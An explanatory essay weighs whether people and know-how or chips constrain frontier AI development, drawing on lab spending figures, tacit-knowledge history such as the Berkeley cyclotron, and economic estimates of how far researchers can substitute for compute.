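# Are people and know-how, rather than chips, the bottleneck to frontier AI?

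## What goes into a frontier model, and what makes one input the bottleneck?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the latest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each model is a very large mathematical function. The numbers inside it, called weights, start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the function predicts text well and does useful work. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Producing it takes chips, money, data, researchers and an organization that can combine them.

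Which of these inputs is scarcest matters to governments and companies. If chips are scarcest, the company with the most chips should lead, and one country can hold another back by restricting chip sales. If people and know-how are scarcest, hiring, secrecy and immigration rules matter more. Much of the argument is about compute, the processing power of AI chips, which people measure by arithmetic operations, number of chips or money.

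### How developers build a model

Frontier companies disclose little about how they use their compute, so the most complete account comes from a smaller project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that also released the data, code and training logs. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese company's technical report, covers a model with 1.6 trillion weights that is much nearer the frontier. DeepSeek estimates that this model trails the leaders in reasoning by about three to six months.

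Before committing months of chip time to one large model, a developer trains many small ones to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calls these experiments "derisking runs" and separates them from the final training run, which produces the released model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a company wants to be sure its method is right before using it in a long, costly run.

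Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, though. They often score no better than chance on math and code tests, which makes it hard to tell a good change from a useless one. The Olmo team got around this by measuring how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which can show progress before the model gets any answers right. Some ideas also work in small models but fail in larger ones. DeepSeek found that one promising way of widening the path between a network's layers often made training unstable in networks with many layers, and its researchers had to work out a mathematical constraint to keep training stable. So this stage needs both chips and people who can judge what to try and which small results to trust.

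Developing a model takes a lot of chips, even before the final training run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million chip-hours behind Olmo 3. Development (experiments, comparisons and failed runs) took 82% of them, and the final runs took 18%. Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar split at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. Their *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts final runs at roughly 10 to 23% of spending on research compute, which is used to develop models rather than serve users. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted, even though its final run was smaller.

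Data comes next, though in practice this stage overlaps with the previous one. A data pipeline is the people, software and contracts that collect, filter, write, generate and grade training data. The Olmo 3 team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) from web pages, code and academic PDFs, removed duplicates, and drew a mixture of about 6 trillion from it. Choosing a mixture takes experiments. Morrison and colleagues attribute to development 97.5% of the chip-hours spent on data mixing and the short training stage tied to it. Models also wrote some of the data, which took another 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer. Those hours were on different chips and are not included in the 8.34 million. A good part of the "data" budget therefore pays for compute and staff time.

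The final training run starts with a large amount of text. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage, which took nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. Shorter stages on higher-quality text and long documents brought the total to about 47 days. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. The first stage depends more than any other on having many chips working together and engineers who can keep them running.

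After training on bulk text, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate worked answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A set of these automatically graded tasks is called a training environment. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then merged them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

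Post-training took the Olmo team only about nine days, but they had to run each step several times with different settings because they had less theory to go on. They lost at least one day of the reinforcement learning to unstable runs.

Developers test a model throughout its development to decide which version to carry forward after each stage. Testing reasoning models is expensive because they write long answers. The larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days from the start of training to the last test and cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, the chip-hours used to develop the whole family would cost nearly $14 million. The Olmo 3 paper lists 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors.

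### Explicit, tacit and organizational knowledge

Much of what those people know is written down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as knowledge that words or symbols can express, so it can be stored in documents and computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and that perhaps nobody can. It consists of skill and judgment that people learn by doing the work, often alongside someone who already knows how. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell" (cited in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*).

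One example is the cyclotron, a machine that whirls charged particles between the poles of a magnet until they are fast enough to break up atomic nuclei. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley developed it in the early 1930s and published many papers about it. Dennis writes that builders elsewhere still often could not get one to work without one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists in the country, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington.

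Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The Headmaster and His School* describes some of what the papers left out. The early machines relied on sealing wax to hold their vacuum, and the wax cracked, so staff spent hours and sometimes days hunting for a leak. Japanese physicists who had visited Berkeley copied every detail of the machines, including the makeshift repairs, presumably because they could not tell which details mattered.

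By 1939, according to the same history, almost every cyclotron laboratory in the world had a direct tie to Berkeley. These ties are only limited evidence that the laboratories needed Berkeley's help, because the account is Berkeley's own and people would have gone to the leading laboratory to learn even if they could have managed without it. The Paris cyclotron is better evidence. Frédéric Joliot, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on radioactivity, tried to build it on his own, got the magnet design wrong, and needed help from Berkeley to make it run.

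Tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Dennis describes the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in the "golden hands" of one particular technician in each laboratory. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. So a shortage of know-how can end without anyone training more experts. (His main subject is nuclear weapons, where he thinks a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program down without stopping it.)

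Organizational know-how is what a group can do because its specialists, tools and routines fit together. No single member holds it. Berkeley had this too. Two-man crews ran the cyclotron in shifts on a weekly schedule, and by July 1937 they ran it around the clock. William Brobeck, a mechanical engineer, volunteered when he discovered that the laboratory's staff had never heard of preventive maintenance, and from then on engineers and physicists designed the machines together. Physicists elsewhere who rushed their cyclotrons into research often faced repairs they could not easily make. A single Berkeley graduate could get a cyclotron running in another city, but he could not bring the crews and engineers with him.

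Ettinger and colleagues describe a division of labor in choosing a model's training data. Researchers tested individual data sources separately, in quick loops, and central tests then checked whether the combined mixture made a better model that still responded well to post-training. A rival who hired one of the data researchers would get that person's judgment about data, but would still have to build the central tests and find colleagues who trusted the results enough to drop their own favorite ideas.

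### Four tests of scarcity

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress most while the other inputs stay fixed. Olmo 3's training cluster had one during reinforcement learning, when one group of chips generated the model's attempts and another used those attempts to update its weights. Morrison and colleagues report that the updating chips sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts. Adding more of them would not have sped up training. Adding generating chips would not have fully solved the problem either, because a few very long answers could still delay the rest.

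For a whole laboratory the bottleneck is harder to see. Four tests help:

- Share of spending. This is the easiest to look up. But a laboratory can spend heavily on something plentiful just because it uses a lot of it.
- The price of one more unit. If a laboratory would gladly pay far more for the next unit than it paid for the last, it is short of that input. List prices can hide this, for instance when a seller has a waiting list or a government restricts exports. A team that works well together may have no price at all, short of the price of the whole company.
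- The time a newcomer needs to obtain the input. Money shortens some waits more than others. It can get a buyer to the front of a queue for chips, but it cannot give a new graduate ten years of experience.
- How far other inputs can replace it. Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. At σ = 0 one input cannot replace the other at all, and extra units of one are useless without more of the other. In the standard formula, a σ between 0 and 1 means that more of one input helps for a while, until output nears a ceiling that only the other can raise. At 1 there is no ceiling, though each further replacement costs more, and above 1 a laboratory could in principle do without one of the two.

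The tests can identify different inputs as the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory rents 50,000 chips at $20,000 a year each, for a total of $1 billion. It also employs ten engineers who know how to keep large training runs from crashing. Each earns $2 million a year and can look after 4,000 chips, so 40,000 chips do useful work and 10,000 sit idle.

Engineers are the bottleneck here, even though they account for only 2% of the budget. Another thousand chips would add $20 million to the bill and nothing to the output, while one more engineer, for $2 million, would let the laboratory use 4,000 idle chips that it already pays $80 million for. It would make sense to offer that engineer many times the going salary. Engineers are also the bottleneck by the replacement test, since no number of chips can do their job, and by the time test if chips take six months to arrive and an engineer takes three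 years to train.

Then the laboratory hires three more engineers. Thirteen engineers can look after 52,000 chips, so all 50,000 run and chips become the bottleneck. The three hires cost $6 million, about 0.6% of the budget. The example also depends on the three years it takes to train an engineer. If anyone could learn the job in a week, the shortage would leave just as many chips idle, but only for a week.

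### Compute or know-how

Some people think compute decides who leads in AI. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes their reasoning that AI development is capital-intensive, so the leaders should be companies with a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold. On this view, talent can't make up for a lack of compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and ideas leak to rivals in a way that chips don't.

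Those who think people and know-how are the bottleneck point out that chips can be bought, except where export rules forbid it, and that the same chips can produce a good or a poor model depending on who uses them. They can also argue that if most research compute goes into experiments to find out what works, the money mainly buys knowledge. Denain and Wu conclude that a competitor who learned what works from the leaders could match the leaders' results for a fraction of the cost.

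Comparing the two views requires a measure of who is ahead. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of model ability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

Both sides can accept that experiments use most of the compute. They disagree about how easily the results spread to rivals who didn't pay for them, which economists call a spillover. If the lessons of a billion dollars of experiments fit into a paper or a rumor, followers catch up cheaply, and the leader's advantage must come from something else, most likely compute. If the lessons stay in the heads of a few people and the habits of their teams, a follower with plenty of chips can stay behind for years. The bottleneck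 may also differ between laboratories, since a leader with experienced teams and a newcomer with a new data center probably lack different things.

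## What do laboratories spend on chips and on people?

Frontier AI companies spend far more on compute than on people. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. All three spent more than half of their total on compute.

| Millions of dollars (share of total) | Research compute | Compute for users | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
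| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 (42%) | 2,700 (28%) | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | in staff column | 9,700 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 (45%) | 38 (12%) | 48 (15%) | 86 (27%) | 314 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 (59%) | 9 (3%) | 72 (23%) | 48 (15%) | 312 |

The Chinese figures are more reliable, because MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. MiniMax spent about $3 on research compute for every dollar it spent on staff, and Z.ai spent about $2.50. Both spent more than they earned. Z.ai spent more than eleven times its revenue, so its budget mostly reflects how it chose to spend investors' money.

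The figures for Anthropic come from press reports. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies spending of $9.7 billion. It put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion. It also reported a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving users cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and every other expense, so Anthropic's payroll was smaller than that by an unknown amount. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

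Anthropic later filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, which allows a rough check on the compute total. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports that compute cost $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, or about $0.9 billion. Compute costs quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when they reached $5.6 billion, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That puts the earlier quarter at about $1.4 billion. Tully's ratio of sales to compute for the last quarter of 2025 implies about $3 billion. If the third quarter fell somewhere between its neighbors, the year's total was between $6.7 billion and $8.4 billion. Epoch AI's $6.8 billion is within that range, near the low end.

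### Where the research compute goes

Denain and Wu's range of 10 to 23% comes from three estimates of the share of research compute spending that went to final training runs. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), 12.3% at Z.ai (of $216 million) and 22.6% at MiniMax (of $141 million).

These percentages are rough. The Chinese companies disclosed what they spent on research compute but not what each run cost, so Denain and Wu had to work that out from the estimated number of operations in each run:

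cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches. Denain and Wu use a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H800. At 25% utilization, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on these chips needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu think utilization could plausibly be from 15 to 35%, and the price from $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. They ran 50,000 simulations with different values to see how much the answer might vary.

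MiniMax's share for final runs is the least certain. About 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu also give a total of $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total should be higher and the share for final runs lower.

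Another problem is that the percentages measure spending rather than computation. Chips are idle more of the time during experiments than during final training runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at the results. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

Even so, final training runs account for less than half of the spending at all three companies. The rest pays for basic research, unreleased models, experiments and training data, so researchers use most of the research chips to work out what to do.

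This makes hiring more expensive than it looks. Suppose 400 researchers share $4 billion worth of experiments a year, or $10 million each. If the laboratory hires 100 more and buys no more chips, each researcher's share falls to $8 million. The new researchers may still be worth hiring, since they bring ideas and may choose better experiments, but the laboratory will probably get less from each of them than it got from each of the first 400. To keep everyone at $10 million, it would have to spend another $1 billion a year on chips, which is likely to be several times what it pays the new researchers.

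Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers skip some of the exploration. If they do, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it. Denain and Wu don't think the comparison is conclusive, because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and added third-quarter results on November 2. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that pay averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. At that average, the $1.7 billion total implies a staff of about 5,300. Pay made up about 10% of the quarter's operating expenses, which were $17.5 billion according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

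Much of this pay is in stock, as the French site Developpez.com notes in *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. Nolan's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much. Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion, which excludes stock pay and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Its actual operating loss was $567 million. The two results differ by $3.1 billion, and subtracting the donation charge leaves about $1.1 billion in stock pay, or two thirds of the pay bill. If the donation program is counted as an employee benefit and added to the $1.7 billion, people account for 21% of expenses.

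Anthropic still spent much more on compute than on pay. Compute rented at short notice cost it $5.0 billion in the quarter, almost three times what it spent on pay, in addition to its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. This higher price is better evidence of a shortage than the total bill, because it shows how much Anthropic was willing to pay for additional compute. It paid well above its usual price, even though this helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss.

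It is less clear that the shortage was in research. Revenue grew 47% in the same quarter, so much of the extra compute may have gone to customers. And short rentals can cost more than long ones even when compute is plentiful.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of spending over the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That would cover about 130 years of pay at the third quarter's rate. The comparison somewhat favors compute, because a company can order data centers many years ahead but its employees can resign, so the accounts include no similar figure for future pay. Much of the capacity will also serve users. Still, the commitments show that Anthropic expects to need much more compute and doesn't want to rely on finding it when the time comes. According to Tully, 70% by value of the $630 billion in contracts listed in October was non-cancellable,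 so Anthropic must pay for that share whether or not it uses the capacity.

Money was not Anthropic's immediate constraint. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of expenses at the third-quarter rate. That amount is only about a sixth of the commitments, so the company is relying on future revenue or investors for the rest.

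The prospectus is less helpful on how much Anthropic depends on particular people. The company lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also reports that its seven co-founders have joint control of 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Both facts tie the company to a few people as leaders and owners, but they don't show how hard it would be to replace a good researcher. Risk sections are also weak evidence, since companies use them to warn investors about almost anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's runs to 94 pages. In it the company also says that its models "increasingly perform our research", so its dependence on researchers may already be changing.

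OpenAI has no public equivalent. It submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and by late October Parekh expected it to list in 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describes accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That fits the pattern at the other companies, although Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI, and some of the money may have paid for things other than chips.

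### What high pay says about scarcity

Chips are the largest item in laboratories' budgets, but people who think talent is the bottleneck can point to how much laboratories pay individual employees. Anthropic pays its average employee about $1.3 million a year, and Meta reportedly gave one researcher a package worth more than $1 billion. They can argue that companies would pay this much only for something very scarce.

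Exceptional researchers may be scarce even if researchers in general are not. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion a year on experiments, and one exceptional researcher makes the whole program 5% more productive, perhaps by spotting dead ends early. The laboratory then gets results that would otherwise have cost $4.2 billion, so the researcher is worth $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. A pay offer that sounds absurd can therefore be reasonable if the researcher improves the use of that many chips.

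How much the laboratory has to pay depends on who else is available. Suppose only one person can direct the program, and the second-best candidate would make it 4.5% more productive, worth $180 million, and would take the job for $2 million. The laboratory should pay the best candidate no more than $22 million, because above that price the second-best candidate is the better bargain. If the second-best candidate would add only 1%, worth $40 million, the limit rises to $162 million, even though the best candidate is no better than before. Economists explain the earnings of star singers and chief executives in much the same way.

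The same laboratory might gain little from hiring additional ordinary researchers. One who made the program 0.03% more productive would be worth $1.2 million a year, slightly less than the average pay at Anthropic. So a laboratory could sensibly offer one person $162 million and reject the next hundred applicants.

Compute also pushes up researchers' pay. A researcher who adds 5% to the value of a $4 billion program adds $200 million, but would add only about $7 million to a program the size of MiniMax's. When research budgets grow tenfold, the best people become about ten times as valuable to their employers, even if they are no more skilled or scarce than before. Offers to top researchers may therefore be rising because laboratories have more chips for them to direct. A laboratory hiring a rival's researcher may also be paying for what that person knows about the rival's experiments, in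 which case the scarce resource is knowledge more than talent.

Anthropic's average pay is harder to explain by a few stars alone. If 100 employees earned $20 million a year each, they would account for $2 billion of the roughly $6.8 billion annual pay bill, and the other 5,200 would still average more than $900,000. High pay seems to extend well beyond the stars, which is better evidence for a general shortage of people, though not conclusive. Two thirds of the pay is stock, whose value depends on what investors think of the company. Anthropic may also pay everyone well to keep its teams together, which would make sense if its advantage lies in organizational know-how.

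A company that can buy as many chips and hire as many people as it likes at the going price should shift money between them until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. MiniMax spends three times as much on research compute as on staff, so adding 1% to its research compute costs three times as much as adding 1% to its staff. If the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, 1% more compute should also yield about three times as much additional research as 1% more staff. The ratio would be higher for researchers alone, because the staff figure includes everyone else on the payroll.

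The condition often fails because a company can't always buy the chips or hire the team it wants. Its budget then understates its need for whichever it can't get.

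## Can better researchers make up for fewer chips?

A laboratory that can't get enough chips can try to hire more researchers, or better ones. How far this helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Economists use σ in a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. The usual one for two inputs is

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is research output, K is research compute and L is research labor. Labor is adjusted for skill, so someone who gets twice as much done counts as two people. The weight a sets how much compute matters. For example, if K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.7, a 1% increase in compute raises output by about 0.7%. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

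A value of 0.7 for a is realistic, since compute makes up 72% of Z.ai's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 75% of MiniMax's. Suppose the leading laboratory has one unit of each input and an output of 1, and a rival has a tenth of the chips. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the rival matches the leader's output if 0.7√0.1 + 0.3√L = 1. The rival's chips contribute 0.22, so it needs 6.7 times the leader's labor to contribute the other 0.78.

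| σ | Rival's output with the leader's research labor | Research labor it needs to keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% of the leader's | about 7 times the leader's |
| 1 | 20% | about 215 times |
| 0.5 | 14% | no amount is enough |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.7/K + 0.3/L). When K is 0.1, the compute term alone is 7, so the rival's output can never exceed one seventh of the leader's. If the rival has as much research labor as the leader (L = 1), its output is already 1/7.3 of the leader's, and hiring more researchers would add almost nothing.

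It could still try to get more out of each chip. If its engineers made its chips do eight times as much useful work, K would in effect rise to 0.8, and 2.4 times the leader's labor would be enough. So good researchers can get more out of the same compute, even where they can't replace it. This closes the gap only if the leader doesn't adopt the same improvements.

The results also depend on a. At σ = 1, lowering a to 0.5 cuts the labor the rival needs from 215 times the leader's to 10 times. The formula also breaks down at extremes. At σ = 2, it implies that a laboratory with no chips could match the leader with eleven times the labor, even though it couldn't train a model. A σ that fits small changes in the mix of chips and labor may therefore be wrong for a tenfold gap in chips.

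### Estimating σ from what laboratories bought

The main attempt to measure σ is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily use compute in place of people, they should have responded by giving each researcher much more of it. For example, when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a σ of 1 means that companies double the compute per researcher, and a σ of about 2.6 means that they raise it sixfold.

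That is roughly what Whitfill and Wu found when they counted compute in plain operations. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. With that value, the rival in the example would need only about five times the leader's labor.

They then counted experiments near the size of the latest models, because these take more compute as models grow. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, the price of experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as if they had no alternative. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the margin of error includes zero, so the result amounts to almost no substitution.

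The data are weak for both estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for compute spent on experiments. They instead took The Information's report that OpenAI spent a dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is nearly the reverse, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

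A wrong ratio causes little error in the plain estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes. It causes more error in the estimate based on frontier experiments. The number of full-size experiments a company can run is its experimental compute divided by the compute in a training run, and a fixed ratio makes that number constant by assumption. The calculation also uses compute to explain the ratio of compute to staff, so some of its very close fit is automatic. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

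The plain estimate is probably too high because the method attributes all of the increase in compute per researcher to cheaper chips. Companies also increased it because larger models worked better. If cheaper chips were the only cause, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate completely.

The data had other gaps. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and for many years the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the plain estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but this one moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. In the example, that change would raise the labor the rival needs from five times the leader's to about 80,000 times.

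The study doesn't settle the value of σ, but it shows that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Labor, compute and data as separate limits

Economists who study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, need to know σ too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They divide the possible limits more finely, into human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems that do research, compute for training, and data. More labor of any kind is less useful without chips to test its ideas on, as is more compute if people still have to make judgments that AI systems can't.

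Data could hold back progress even with plenty of researchers and chips, but there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of bulk text gives a one-time gain, while laboratories may be able to keep producing more data for post-training.

By one rough calculation, the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute both triple each year, which makes it hard to tell which of them is driving progress. The best proposed remedy is for laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper one is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

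The survey would work better if it asked about larger changes. In the example above, doubling the researchers raises output by 26% if σ is 2 and by 18% if σ is 0.5, and few managers could reliably tell those apart. With ten times the researchers, the increases are 172% and 37%.

Without good measurements, researchers have to assume an answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that only experimental compute drives better algorithms. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI systems will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would have if the earlier trend had continued. In an appendix, they add human labor to the model and get the same result,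 provided that hiring slows along with compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does nearly the opposite and leaves out experimental and training compute. Its model uses a σ of 0.61 between different research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Those values come from an earlier economic model, so they aren't new evidence that chips and researchers are hard to substitute for each other.

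### Do better methods need more compute?

A lab with few chips can do well if good ideas take little compute to find and work equally well at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second condition in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and measured how much compute different designs needed to predict text equally well.

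Most improvements since 2017 helped only a little, and by about the same amount at every model size tested. Few of the changes cut the compute a small model needed by half or more. Their effects also overlapped. Combining all the changes, including the move away from an older design, cut compute 7.9-fold, while multiplying their separate effects together would predict a 21.7-fold cut.

The exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which compares the tokens in a passage directly and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 levels of training compute and got a factor of 352. They calculated another 3.7-fold gain, also dependent on scale, from better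 balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Together, these two gains account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain, if each doubling of efficiency counts equally.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The 2023 budgets were about a million times larger than the smallest runs in the comparison, so a small error in the trend makes a large difference to the estimate for 2023. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and newer reasoning methods.

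Other work supports the general pattern. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but noted that older designs can beat the Transformer at small sizes. It found no good evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted advances by whether they seemed to depend on scale, then tested them on a small model. The scale-dependent ones had no effect or made the model slightly worse, while the others improved it.

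Two present-day laboratories that both use Transformers already have most of this gain, so it doesn't imply a wider gap between them than the difference in their chips. The next idea of this kind could widen the gap. Going by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in compute a little more than doubled the total gain from better algorithms, so a similar idea would be worth roughly twice as much to a laboratory with ten times the compute. The smaller laboratory might also test the idea, see little benefit and drop it.

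On the other hand, many good ideas have taken little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half could also have been developed under a cap of eight H100 chips.

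The Transformer is one of the advances that took little compute to find. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, roughly one eighty-thousandth of what DeepSeek later used to pretrain V3. Yet the Transformer has the largest known gains from scale of any idea, and achieving them took a great deal of compute.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute, and many of the papers don't include the larger tests that would show whether an idea still works in a big model. Barnett also leaves out secret work at the leading companies and counts a minor adjustment the same as the Transformer. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount needed has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one would need 10²⁴ operations by 2028, about a third of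 what V3's pretraining used. A small laboratory could more easily get enough compute to search for ideas in 2017 than it can now.

### Closing a tenfold gap

Anson Ho weighs these considerations in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) and concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't keep up with them. Gaps that large are realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

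Ho considers three ways a lab might make up for having fewer chips: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. To narrow the gap, each has to help that lab more than it helps the leaders. A leader with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage if both labs become three times as efficient.

A shortage of chips might make a laboratory more inventive. It has a strong reason to save compute, and it can take more risks because it loses less when a training run fails. But leading laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. A laboratory short of chips may therefore also be short of top researchers, though some people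 will accept lower pay to work in their own country or on open models.

Ho also points out that the Transformer, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies had excellent researchers as well as chips, and the Transformer paper's experiments needed very few chips. Ho concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute.

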